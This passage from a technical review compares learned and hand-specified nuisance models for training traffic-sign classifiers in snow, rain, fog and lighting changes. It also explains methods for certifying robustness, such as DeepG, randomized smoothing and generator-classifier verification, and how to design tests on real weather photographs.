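On real photographs, direct training scored 3.5 points higher than training with the learned model. The learned model gave the higher worst-case score, but Wong and Kolter measured the worst case on images from the same generator that had produced the training images. A network trained against a generator's worst images should do well on more of them, whether or not their lighting is realistic.

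The learned model's lead also depends on the radius. It was only 1.4 points at radius 7.35, which covers half of the real lightings, and 8.3 points at radius 17, where the generator's dark shadows already hid objects. A fairer worst-case test would use the dataset's real photographs, scoring the network on the one it does worst on out of the 25 for each scene. This would show whether training against generated extremes helps with real ones.

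### Brightness, where the formula matched the test

In *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024) trained classifiers on dark house numbers and tested them on images that a standard brightness function had made much brighter. This gave the hand-specified methods an advantage, because AugMix and a simpler random-brightening method both used the same function in training. The learned methods used a generator from Robey and colleagues, trained on real dark and bright photographs.

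They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group the test images by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, bright images | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Norm-bounded attacks | 50.7% | 36.2% |
| Random brightening | 77.7% | 19.0% |
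| AugMix | 82.6% | 7.8% |
| Worst of several AugMix images | 82.7% | 5.8% |
| MDA | 78.4% | 7.7% |
| MRT | 79.8% | 7.0% |
| MAT | 80.3% | 5.5% |

AugMix was 2.3 points more accurate than MAT, the best learned method. If the published ranges are standard deviations over the five runs, this difference is borderline significant, with a p-value of about 0.05 on a Welch test, which compares two averages with unequal spread. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the version that trains on the worst of several AugMix images.

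Plain AugMix had a higher calibration error than MAT, but choosing the worst AugMix images removed nearly all of the difference. In this experiment, the better calibration seems to have come from searching for hard images, which works with either kind of model, rather than from the learned model.

### Snow and rain in the 2026 study

The strongest evidence for learned models comes from Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*. They trained the same small classifier that Robey and colleagues used on 19,610 clear CURE-TSR images of 14 kinds of sign, tested it on 3,334 images at each of five levels of snow and rain, and averaged every score over five training runs.

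At the worst level of snow, MDA, MRT and MAT scored 76.1%, 76.2% and 75.8%. The three methods without a learned model scored roughly 55% to 65%, and AugMix scored lowest. The table gives the results for the worst level of rain. The number after each learned method's name is the severity of the effects in training.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% | over 30% |
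| Norm-bounded attacks | 54.0% | over 30% |
| AugMix | 29.7% | 54.6% |
| MDA, severity 5 | 59.2% | 20–22% |
| MRT, severity 5 | 59.5% | 20–22% |
| MAT, severity 5 | 62.8% | 20.6% |
| MDA, severity 2 | 66.1% | not stated |
| MAT, severity 2 | 70.2% | not stated |

MAT was 33 points more accurate than AugMix, or 40 with mild training, but ordinary training also beat AugMix by 28. With severe training, MDA was only 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary training. Most of the gap between AugMix and the learned models is therefore due to AugMix doing worse than ordinary training.

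Mild training was much better than severe training for the heaviest rain, possibly because heavy rain hides so much of a 32-pixel sign that the generator's images no longer show which sign it is. For snow, severe training was better by 2 to 3 points. The meaning of "severity 2" is unclear because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues describe severity as a limit on the nuisance space but use the dataset's level numbers for it. The mild versions might come from a generator fitted to level-2 rain, or from a smaller range of settings in one generator.

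If a classifier is overconfident throughout, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, AugMix would have been about 84% confident in the heaviest rain and MAT about 83%, so MAT's lower calibration error reflects higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. In the heaviest snow, MAT would have been about 96% confident while being right 76% of the time. A car that slows down only when its sign classifier reports low confidence would get little warning from either model.

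The significance tests compare only MDA with MAT, at the worst level of each condition:

| Condition and training severity | Measure | 95% interval for MDA minus MAT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 5 | Accuracy | −1.3 to 1.9 points | 0.650 |
| Snow, 5 | Calibration error | −1.0 to 1.6 points | 0.591 |
| Rain, 2 | Accuracy | −7.2 to −1.0 points | 0.016 |
| Rain, 2 | Calibration error | −2.2 to 5.4 points | 0.343 |

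For snow, the intervals are narrow enough to show that MDA, which needs less computation, is about as accurate as MAT. For rain, MAT was significantly more accurate, although the abstract says that MDA is comparable "without incurring a statistically significant drop in performance". The researchers also chose the training severity that gave the best test results, and the p-values don't account for that choice. No statistical test compares a learned model with AugMix or ordinary training.

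Two hybrids start MAT's gradient search from a random setting or from the worst of ten. Neither was clearly better than MAT alone. Ordinary training was fastest, followed by norm-bounded attacks, MDA, MRT and MAT. MDA needs only one generated image per training image, yet it took longer than ten gradient steps on the pixels, so the generator is evidently much slower than this tiny classifier. With a large detector, generating the images would take up a smaller share of the training time.

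### What the learned models knew about the test

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude from the rain results that analytical augmentations such as AugMix are insufficient and that learned models consistently do better. But the two methods used different information, since the generator was trained on CURE-TSR's own snow and rain and AugMix's operations were unrelated to either.

A fair comparison would test a learned model of snow against a hand-specified model of snow whose parameters are fitted to the same photographs, but none of these four papers includes such a hand-specified model. Unlabelled photographs of snow are easy to collect, and a generator can learn from them while AugMix can't. If a team has such photographs, it is reasonable to credit the method that uses them. But engineers can also use photographs to set the parameters of hand-specified models, such as fog density or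 snowflake size.

The snow and rain in the dataset raise a more basic problem, because both were made with the video-effects program After Effects. The signs in *CURE-TSR* are cropped from a larger set of videos of real and computer-generated streets. According to *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), the dataset's makers created rain by combining a gradient, a bluish colour filter and a model of raindrops. They set the five levels of each condition by eye, with level 1 mild enough that people can see the signs as well as without the effect.

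CURE-TSR's weather is therefore a hand-specified nuisance model. The generator learned to imitate it, and the test measured accuracy on the original. Someone with the After Effects project could have trained a classifier on exactly the same snow as in the test, rather than on a learned approximation. An analytical method also made the dataset's rain streaks, although *From Snow to Rain* argues that generators can reproduce snow texture and rain streaks that analytical methods cannot simulate convincingly.

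Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the weather in CURE-TSR and ImageNet-C is artificial, but they call it quite realistic and an effective stand-in when natural data are unavailable. It may work for checking whether a generator can learn an effect from unpaired images, but not for deciding which kind of model captures real snow better.

AugMix also got a poor test in three of the four papers. In one, its scores on ImageNet-C fell below chance. Wong and Kolter couldn't reproduce its published accuracy. The 2026 study left out the penalty for inconsistent answers, a central part of the method, and instead added the ordinary loss on the mixed images. The omission may not explain why AugMix scored 28 points lower than ordinary training, but an engineer should restore the penalty before ruling out AugMix for signs. The engineer should also look at the mixed images, because some of AugMix's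 operations change colours, and colour helps to identify a sign.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair comparison for the sign detector would start with real photographs of signs in snow from the car's own camera. The team would divide them by place and day, so that no sign appears in both parts, and keep one part for the final test. It would then train four versions of the same network:

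| Version | Weather in the training images | Use of the real snow photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None |
| Hand-specified | Particle simulation | Set flake size, density and brightness |
| Learned | Generator | Fit the generator |
| Direct | Real snow | Train on them, with labels |

All four versions need the same clear images, number of training steps and tuning effort. The simulation and the generator should also use the same training method, preferably MDA, since it works with both. The direct version needs labeled photographs, so the team should count the labeling work. The team should also repeat the comparison with a few hundred and a few thousand photographs, because direct training probably gains most from a larger collection, while a simulator with only a few numbers to fit may need very few.

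The test set has to be large. With 3,334 independent images and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 0.75 percentage points. Successive video frames of one sign are far from independent, so the number of different signs matters more than the number of frames.

Some studies cover parts of this design. *FogDrive* (2026) trained and tested YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on computer-generated fog. When trained only on clear images, the detector lost 19% to 61% of its score in fog. Training a separate detector on each fog level recovered nearly all of this loss, falling modestly short only in dense fog. Removing the fog with another network before detection also helped, but much less. These results show how well direct training works when the training and test fog are the same, which is never guaranteed with real fog.

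*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used a prompted image editor to add fog, rain, snow and night to training images, filtered out pictures with invented content, and tested detectors on two sets of real driving photographs that included bad weather. Faster R-CNN trained on the edited images lost less accuracy in bad weather than a version trained only on clear images, but YOLO detectors didn't benefit as much. The comparison didn't include a physics simulation, so it gives little evidence about which kind of model is better. Mohamed and Huang compared simulated fog with real fog photographs and gained about one point at most, but they didn't include a learned generator.

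The lidar experiment by Anand and colleagues, which tested all the options on real snow, comes closest to a matched comparison. Adding real frames helped most. Adding simulated frames helped about half as much when their intensities came from a trained network, and hardly at all when they came from a formula. The two simulations still used unequal information, because only the network had learned from the dataset that the test data came from.

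In both experiments that used real data, Wong and Kolter's on lighting and this one on lidar, direct training did best on ordinary accuracy. The learned model beat direct training only on CIFAR-10 and CURE-TSR, where software had produced the effects. A generator may copy a software effect almost perfectly and then vary it without limit, while real light and snow are harder to copy. Four experiments with different tasks can't establish this explanation, but they are a good reason to try direct training first. It needs no nuisance model, and its score on real snow provides a baseline for judging a simulator or generator.

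## Proving that a network is right over a modelled range

A certificate covers every setting in a range, including those that a test would skip. For an image x with the right label y, it is a proof that

f(G(x, δ)) = y for every δ ∈ Δ,

where f is the network's answer. Each proof applies to one image, so researchers report certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program found a proof. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that the network is wrong at some setting, because most programs simplify the problem in ways that can hide a valid proof.

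### Two routes, worked through for brightness

The first route is to bound a network's outputs over a set of images. Adding the same amount b to every pixel moves the image along a straight line, so a range of brightness is a line segment. Take an image of two pixels, a background of brightness 0.7 and a digit of 0.2, and let b run from −0.2 to 0.2. Suppose a tiny network answers 60 whenever the following margin is positive:

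m = background − digit − 0.3 − 1.5h, where h = max(0, digit − 0.3).

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks.

A crude method bounds each pixel separately. The background lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the digit between 0 and 0.4, and h between 0 and 0.1. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.15 = −0.35, so the proof fails. But this bound combines the darkest background with the brightest digit, which no single value of b can produce.

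A better method keeps track of b. The background is always 0.5 brighter than the digit, so the margin is m = 0.2 − 1.5 max(0, b − 0.1). It stays at 0.2 until b reaches 0.1, then falls to 0.05 at b = 0.2. The margin is positive throughout, which proves that the answer is 60 at every brightness in the range.

A real network has thousands of ReLUs, and each can bend this graph. With several parameters instead of one, the number of pieces becomes unmanageable, so most verifiers enclose each bend between straight lines. In the example, h is never above 0.25(b + 0.2), so the margin is at least 0.2 − 0.375(b + 0.2). This bound is lowest at b = 0.2, where it is again 0.05. In a deep network, the slack from these lines builds up across layers and can push the bound below zero even when the network is right. Splitting the range into smaller pieces reduces the slack but requires more proofs.

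The second route, randomized smoothing, ignores the inside of the network. A program adds random brightness offsets to the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, runs the network on each result and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the network answers 60 with a probability of at least p_A, and gives any other answer with a probability of at most p_B. The most frequent answer then remains 60 for every brightness change smaller than

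R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.256. The formula works because brightening the photograph by b only shifts the bell curve of offsets by b, and the old and new curves overlap heavily. At b = 0.2, the probability of answering 60 can't fall below 61%, whatever the network does.

Smoothing works for networks of any size, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a car would have to run the network many times per frame. The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence, because p_A must be estimated from random draws. If the network outputs 60 on all 1,000 draws, an engineer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 0.993.

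### Bounding rotations with DeepG

When an image rotates, each pixel's brightness follows a curve, because the formula contains sines, cosines and averages of neighbouring pixels. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, a verifier can take simple brightness changes directly, but for geometric changes it needs a method such as DeepG, from 2019, to enclose the possible images first. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG does this:

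1. Rotate the image by a sample of angles. For each pixel, find the straight line that stays below all the sampled values and is as close to them as possible on average.
2. Calculate a limit L on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and this line can change with the angle.
3. Divide the range of angles into short pieces. Within a piece, the gap can't be smaller than its value in the middle minus L times half the width of the piece. If this is negative anywhere, lower the line by the largest shortfall.
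4. Find a line above the curve in the same way, and pass the set of images between the two lines to a verifier.

For example, if the gap is 0.01 in the middle of a piece 0.02 degrees wide, and L is 3 per degree, the gap could shrink to 0.01 − 3 × 0.01 = −0.02 at an edge of the piece. Lowering the line by 0.02 makes it a valid bound for every angle in that piece.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their version of DeepG, Super-DeepG, replaces the slow searches in steps 1 and 3 with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For rotations of CIFAR-10 images, it took 7.6 seconds per image, compared with 2,390 for DeepG. Some of this speedup comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

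Several of their tests used 100 images. The method certified 98 of the MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, as many as the network classified correctly without rotation. It certified 65 of the CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 74 classified correctly without rotation. With so few images, the 65% certification rate has a margin of error of about nine points. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the method certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training for rotation.

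Splitting the range into smaller pieces helped more than bounding the images more tightly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaced DeepG's linear bounds with piecewise linear ones, which are tighter. With the MNIST range split into 6-degree pieces, the piecewise linear bounds certified 91 digits in 28.3 seconds each, while Super-DeepG certified 86 in 1.1 seconds each. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98 in 0.4 seconds each.

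### Smoothing over brightness, rotation and fog

In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) extended smoothing from random pixel noise to random settings of a nuisance model. They report that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. The simplest changes to certify are those where applying one twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. Brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur and shifts have this property, as does a combination of the four. The paper's formula for brightness and contrast, eᵏ(x + b), does not clip pixel values, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an overexposed sign.

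Fog with a fixed airlight has the same property. Applying the fog formula with density β₁ and then β₂ multiplies the transmitted fractions of light, exp(−β₁d) and exp(−β₂d), which gives exactly the fog of density β₁ + β₂. An engineer could therefore smooth over fog density. Fog can only be added, so the random densities should be positive. They could come from an exponential distribution, which Li and colleagues found to give larger guaranteed ranges than other distributions. If these densities average 0.01 per metre and the network outputs 60 at least 90% of the time, the guarantee extends to a density of 0.01 × ln 5 = 0.016 per metre, or visibility down to 186 metres. The system would also need the distances at run time, because it has to add random fog to every frame.

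Two successive rotations of a digital image do not exactly match a single rotation by the combined angle. Turning an image by 15 degrees twice blurs it more than turning it by 30 degrees once, because software averages neighbouring pixels each time. Li and colleagues rotate the image by many sampled angles and use ordinary pixel noise to find how far each rotated image can change before the network's answer might change. They then prove that every angle in between gives an image within that distance of a sampled one. This method certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30 degrees, the first substantial result on a dataset of that size.

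Smoothing has trouble with several geometric changes at once, such as when a car brakes and its camera both turns and moves. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) presents GeoRobust, a tool that searches for the worst combination of changes without access to the network's internals. ImageNet classifiers with more parameters tended to be more robust.

Pixelation, zoom blur and snow don't follow any simple rule for combining settings. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a network to imitate such an effect in the form

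H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where θ is the setting, F₁ and F₂ turn the setting and the image into lists of numbers, and H turns their sum into the altered image. Smoothing then adds random noise to that sum as well as to the setting. With equal Gaussian noise in both places, the guaranteed range is the R from the brightness example divided by

M = √(1 + J²).

J measures how far the effect departs from simple addition. Hao and colleagues calculate it as the largest difference between how fast F₂ changes on the altered image as the setting changes and how fast F₁ changes. If the two rates always agree, J is zero and the range does not shrink, but if J is 3, the range shrinks to less than a third of its size.

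The proof applies to a network that imitates a software effect. Hao and colleagues also bound the imitation error, which they consider negligible in practice. The bound compares the network only with the software effect, so it gives no information about real snow.

### Verifying the generator and classifier as one network

Wong and Kolter also used smoothing for their certificates over learned lighting, so those guarantees are probabilistic. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, wanted certainty. They connect the output of Wong and Kolter's type of generator to the input of the classifier:

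Q(z) = f(G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)z)).

Since x is fixed, the combined network's only input is the short code z. The task is to prove that Q(z) is the right label for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ. In this work, δ is the size of the range, not a single setting.

The difficulty lies in the generator's last layer. It keeps each pixel between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), and a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 of them. The most precise verifiers work with functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues therefore start with a rough approximation and improve it only where necessary:

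1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Have a verifier search for a code that gives a wrong answer. If none exists, the proof is complete, because the enclosed region contains the true curve.
3. If the verifier finds one, check whether its values lie on the true sigmoid curves. If they do, the network really fails at that code.
4. If they don't, the counterexample is an artefact of the approximation. Add a bound with one bend that touches the true curve and excludes the false value, then return to step 2.

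For instance, the verifier might use an output of 0.7 for a sigmoid whose input is 0, although the true output is 0.5. The new bound passes through 0.5 at that point. The program adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round, because too many would slow the verifier.

The loop raised the average certified δ by only about 5% to 13% compared with a precise search that never refined the sigmoids, and it usually took several times as long. The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues could certify with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

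| Change | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | MNIST | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation | MNIST | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear | MNIST | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | CIFAR-10 | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Gaussian blur | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog | CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |

They also compared four ways of training a classifier for sheared digits. The last column gives the percentage of 500 correctly classified digits for which they could rule out one particular wrong answer at δ = 0.1.

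| Training | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on generated shears | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 97.8% | 78.7% | 37.0% |
| Norm-bounded attacks | 97.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 86.6% |

Invariant risk minimization looks for features that work equally well across several sets of training data. On sheared digits, it had nearly the same accuracy as training on norm-bounded attacks but only half the certified share. Accuracy on random settings is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. Part of the difference may arise because its networks are harder to analyse rather than less robust.

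Despite the paper's title, software produced all the changes in these tests. Wu and colleagues adapted the code behind ImageNet-C, and five of the six changes in the first table have short formulas. The developers of Marabou, the verifier Wu and colleagues used, submitted shear on MNIST digits as a benchmark to the international verification competition in 2023 and 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists it as "Real-world distribution shifts". Shear moves each pixel sideways in proportion to its height, which takes one multiplication and one addition per pixel. Super-DeepG certified all 100 of its MNIST digits against a range of shears, working directly from the formula. The benchmark fairly tests whether a verifier can handle a generator, but it can't show that learned sets are needed or that they match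 real-world changes.

These ranges are small. The benchmark's combined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are pixels, so the code has eight numbers. If δ = 0.5 limits each number separately, about one in 2,000 codes drawn from the generator's normal distribution falls within the range. If δ limits the length of the whole code, the share is far smaller.

### GCERT and certificates from text

If the change follows a straight line through the generator's code, a verifier can find every bend along the line, as in the brightness example. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), Yang, Montague and colleagues trace this approach from ExactLine to GCERT (2023), which certifies changes such as weather or facial features in a generative model's code. They point out that GCERT needs many training images for each kind of change, which is a serious obstacle for snow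 on signs.

Their own method, from June 2026, needs no images of the change. Vision-language models such as CLIP turn both pictures and captions into lists of numbers of length 1, called embeddings, and classify a picture by finding the most similar caption. An engineer writes two captions, for example "a photo of a speed limit sign" and "a photo of a speed limit sign covered in snow". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part of length r in this plane and a remainder z⊥, then rotates only the part in the plane:

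γ(φ) = r(cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane and a larger angle φ should mean more snow. The difference in similarity between any two answers then has the form a cos φ + b sin φ + c. This is zero at no more than two angles per turn unless it is zero everywhere, so a program can calculate exactly where the answer changes. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of gyoza dumplings keeps its label as it becomes more triangular, until 77% of the way along the range, where the answer changes to samosa.

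The calculation is exact, but it starts after the network has turned the picture into an embedding. If snow disrupts that earlier step, the embedding of a real snowy sign may be far from the calculated path. Yang and colleagues report that the predicted changes matched real and generated images in their experiments. The method is therefore useful for finding signs that the network is likely to confuse, but the certificate does not cover actual pictures of snowy signs.

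### Network size, random seeds and software errors

Wu and colleagues could verify only classifiers smaller than standard ones such as ResNet. The combined networks in the competition benchmark have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. Verifiers can handle some much larger networks, including one with 138 million parameters in the same competition. The difficulty of verification also depends on how many inputs vary and how wide the range is.

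Networks that label every pixel are even harder to verify, because a proof has to hold for all the pixels at once. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) write that methods with deterministic guarantees don't scale to these networks. The researchers instead sample random changes to the image and use the spread of the outputs to guarantee, with high confidence, that the result holds for all but a small share of further random changes. This is weaker than a certificate, because the remaining share may contain the settings where the network fails. In the rotation tests of Engstrom and colleagues, for example, a classifier with 61% accuracy at random settings scored 3% at the worst ones.

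For the sign system, a team can therefore try to certify a small classifier that reads cropped signs. Extending Super-DeepG from classification to detection is still future work.

Certified accuracy can also depend heavily on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the seed. Their ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. But the share of 100 digits certified against pixel changes of 0.007, less than two brightness steps, averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On photographs of frost on Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

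This experiment used norm-bounded changes and ordinary training, and the spread was largest at a bound where about half the proofs succeeded. Networks trained for robustness to a nuisance model may vary less. Still, the 11 papers that Le and Cao surveyed reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, so some of those improvements may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues' table also gives no measure of spread for MDA's 13-point lead over norm-bounded attacks.

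A team can legitimately train ten networks and deploy the one with the most certificates, because each proof applies to one specific network. It should still count that network's certificates again on new images. In the MNIST experiment, the networks that did best on one half of the images also did best on the other half, but this relationship was weak on the Mars photographs.

Verifiers can be wrong. Brix and colleagues report that Marabou's competition version could mark a property as proved when a counterexample existed, because of a problem with an outside solver. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were incorrect. Important proofs in a safety case are worth checking with a second tool.

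### What a certificate over a learned set means for the road

A certificate for a learned model of snow covers only the images that the generator can produce within δ, so its relevance to real roads depends on how faithfully the generator reproduces real snow. To apply the certificate to a real image of a snowy sign, an engineer would have to know that the generator can produce that image within δ.

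In practice the real image is never exactly in the set, so the engineer would also have to certify a margin around it. Current verifiers can't cover a large enough margin. In Wong and Kolter's necessary subset test, the closest generated CIFAR-10 image typically differed from the target by 18 brightness steps per pixel. The 2024 competition's benchmark for vision transformers, also on CIFAR-10, uses a margin of one step.

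A poor generator can make a proof easier. A generator that ignores z and always returns the clear photograph would give a certificate for every image that the classifier gets right. In Wu and colleagues' results, the same CIFAR-10 classifier had an average certified δ for fog of 0.287 with one generator and 0.194 with another. Certified figures from different generators are therefore not comparable without evidence of what each δ looks like.

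Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but reply that mismatches between a formal specification and reality are common in verification and often unavoidable. They also argue that a failed proof is useful, because people can inspect the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps only when the proof fails. If the generator can't produce images of wet snow, the proof may still succeed, and no counterexample will reveal the omission.

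Hand-specified sets can also differ from the real variation, so a proof over one doesn't guarantee that the network is right on real images. DeepG's proofs apply to photographs that software has rotated by averaging neighbouring pixels, whereas a tilted camera captures a new image with new sensor noise. A proof over the fog formula doesn't cover patchy fog or the halos around street lamps.

The gap is easier to inspect with a formula than with a learned set. An engineer can list the fog formula's assumptions, such as uniform density and one airlight colour, and check each with measurements. The range is also in physical units, so the engineer can see that a proof for visibility down to 186 metres doesn't cover an operating domain that extends down to 100 metres. In contrast, nobody can tell from δ = 0.1 how much snow a proof covers. A learned set's assumptions are spread over the generator's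 weights and training photographs, so the engineer has to find omissions by comparing its output with real images.

Inspecting the formula can reveal that it omits halos, but not how often halos cause errors. Snow stuck to a sign has no standard formula to inspect, so a certificate over learned snow may be the only one available. A team that uses one should publish generated images from the edge of the certified range next to real photographs, and report how closely the generator can reproduce real snowy signs within that range, measured on the digits alone.

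## Testing against real conditions and estimating what no model covers

A team needs real photographs to find out how often the sign detector will be wrong in real snow, because a good score or a certificate on generated snow doesn't show this. It should set aside some photographs for each condition and compare the detector's failures on them with its failures on simulated images. It should also have people check a sample of the simulated images for changed labels, and then test several conditions at once.

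### Setting real photographs aside

The team has to choose its test photographs before it fits or trains anything. If the team uses a photograph to set the flake size in a simulator or to train a generator, a later test on that photograph is too easy, even if the detector did not train on it.

Testing on a few hundred signs per condition gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the detector misses 25 of 500 signs in fog, the measured error rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 7%. These have to be 500 different signs, not 500 video frames.

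Public datasets are a good place to start. ACDC, made by Sakaridis and colleagues, contains about 4,000 real driving photographs, divided almost equally among fog, rain, snow and night. People labelled the pixels as road, car, traffic sign and so on. Each photograph is paired with one of the same place in clear daylight, although the traffic differs. The labels mark where a sign is but not what is written on it, so a team working on speed limits would have to add that.

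In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) separate the factors more strictly. They collected photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, buses and chairs, that each differ from the training images in one way: the object's shape, pose or texture, its surroundings, or the weather. They found many by searching the web for odd combinations such as "car+hotdog". They threw out pictures in which several things were unusual, so an engineer can attribute a drop in accuracy to one factor. ResNet50 classified 85.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but its accuracy fell by 16.0 points in unfamiliar weather and 6.5 points in unfamiliar surroundings. Object detectors' performance fell most with unfamiliar surroundings and shapes, so a team building a detector can't rely on a ranking of factors from research on classifiers.

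The larger version, *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has 13,762 unusual examples and adds partly hidden objects. The researchers created these occlusions artificially by pasting cut-out animals, plants and people over 40% to 60% of each object. The 1,282 weather examples are spread unevenly across classes, with 191 cars but only 12 sofas, so one mistake on a sofa changes the accuracy for that class by about eight percentage points.

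### Whether synthetic tests predict real ones

Similar error rates on real and simulated fog don't show that the simulation reproduces real failures, because the detector may miss different signs in each. Suppose a team adds simulated fog to ACDC's clear views of 200 signs, and the detector misses 20 signs in these images and 20 in the real foggy views of the same signs. If the failures are unrelated, the detector will miss only about two signs in both conditions. The matching error rates are then a coincidence, and fixing the failures found in simulation may not help in real fog. If the detector misses 15 of the same signs in both, the simulation reproduces most of the failures that occur in real fog.

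Most published comparisons rank networks instead of matching individual failures. They ask whether the networks that do best on synthetic images also do best on real ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for 204 ImageNet classifiers. They noticed that classifiers with higher accuracy on the ordinary test also tend to do better on most other photographs, whether or not anyone designed them to be robust. They therefore measured what they called effective robustness:

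accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy expected from the ordinary test score.

For example, if classifiers that score 76% on the ordinary test usually score 63% on a new set of photographs, one that scores 76% on the ordinary test and 66% on the new set has an effective robustness of 3 points. By this measure, robustness to synthetic effects carried over little or not at all to real changes. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most.

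Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They scored networks that label every pixel, all trained on clear Cityscapes photographs, on ACDC and on Cityscapes photographs altered with the 15 ImageNet-C effects. They used the middle of the five strengths because earlier work had found the weakest too mild and the strongest too severe. The table gives the correlation between the networks' synthetic and real scores, which is 1 if they rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

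| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The researchers concluded that synthetic effects are a reliable stand-in for real conditions when comparing networks, and that photographing bad weather is unnecessary. But they warned that the substitution fails for some conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the analysis in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support.

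That conclusion is too strong for a safety-critical system. The squared correlation, which is the share of the differences between networks that a straight line accounts for, is 58% for the average of all effects but only 12% for fog. Synthetic frost, a photograph of frost laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, which would be odd if the correlations came from imitating the weather well. They more likely arise because better networks do better on everything. Taori and colleagues' measure removes this general advantage, which these correlations still include.

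A correlation also does not measure the size of the error. If every network scored 30 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation could still be 1. In Mohamed and Huang's experiment, training on simulated fog added more than five points in simulated fog and nothing in real fog.

How realistic a simulation looks is a poor guide to how well it predicts. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the simulated snow looks different from real snow, yet it gave the highest correlation. A team therefore has to check each simulated condition against real photographs of that condition.

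### Generated test images and bad labels

Image generators can supply more realistic test images than ImageNet-C's effects. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, also gave them an adjustable strength, which a written instruction such as "in heavy snow" does not provide. For each object class and each condition, they trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator then runs with the weights

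θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

where θ stands for its original weights and s for the strength of the condition. At s = 0 the picture is clear, and the snow builds up as s grows. The researchers switch the adapter off during the early steps of generation, when the layout of the picture forms, so that the object mostly keeps its shape.

An engineer can now look for the smallest s at which a classifier gives a wrong answer on a given picture. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 changes in weather and style at five strengths, and found that their ranking depended on both the condition and its strength. The network that does best in a test at a single strength, like the one on Cityscapes, may therefore not be the best in heavy snow.

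The strength s has no physical unit. Because each class has its own adapter, the same s might produce a dusting of snow on objects of one class and a thick covering on those of another.

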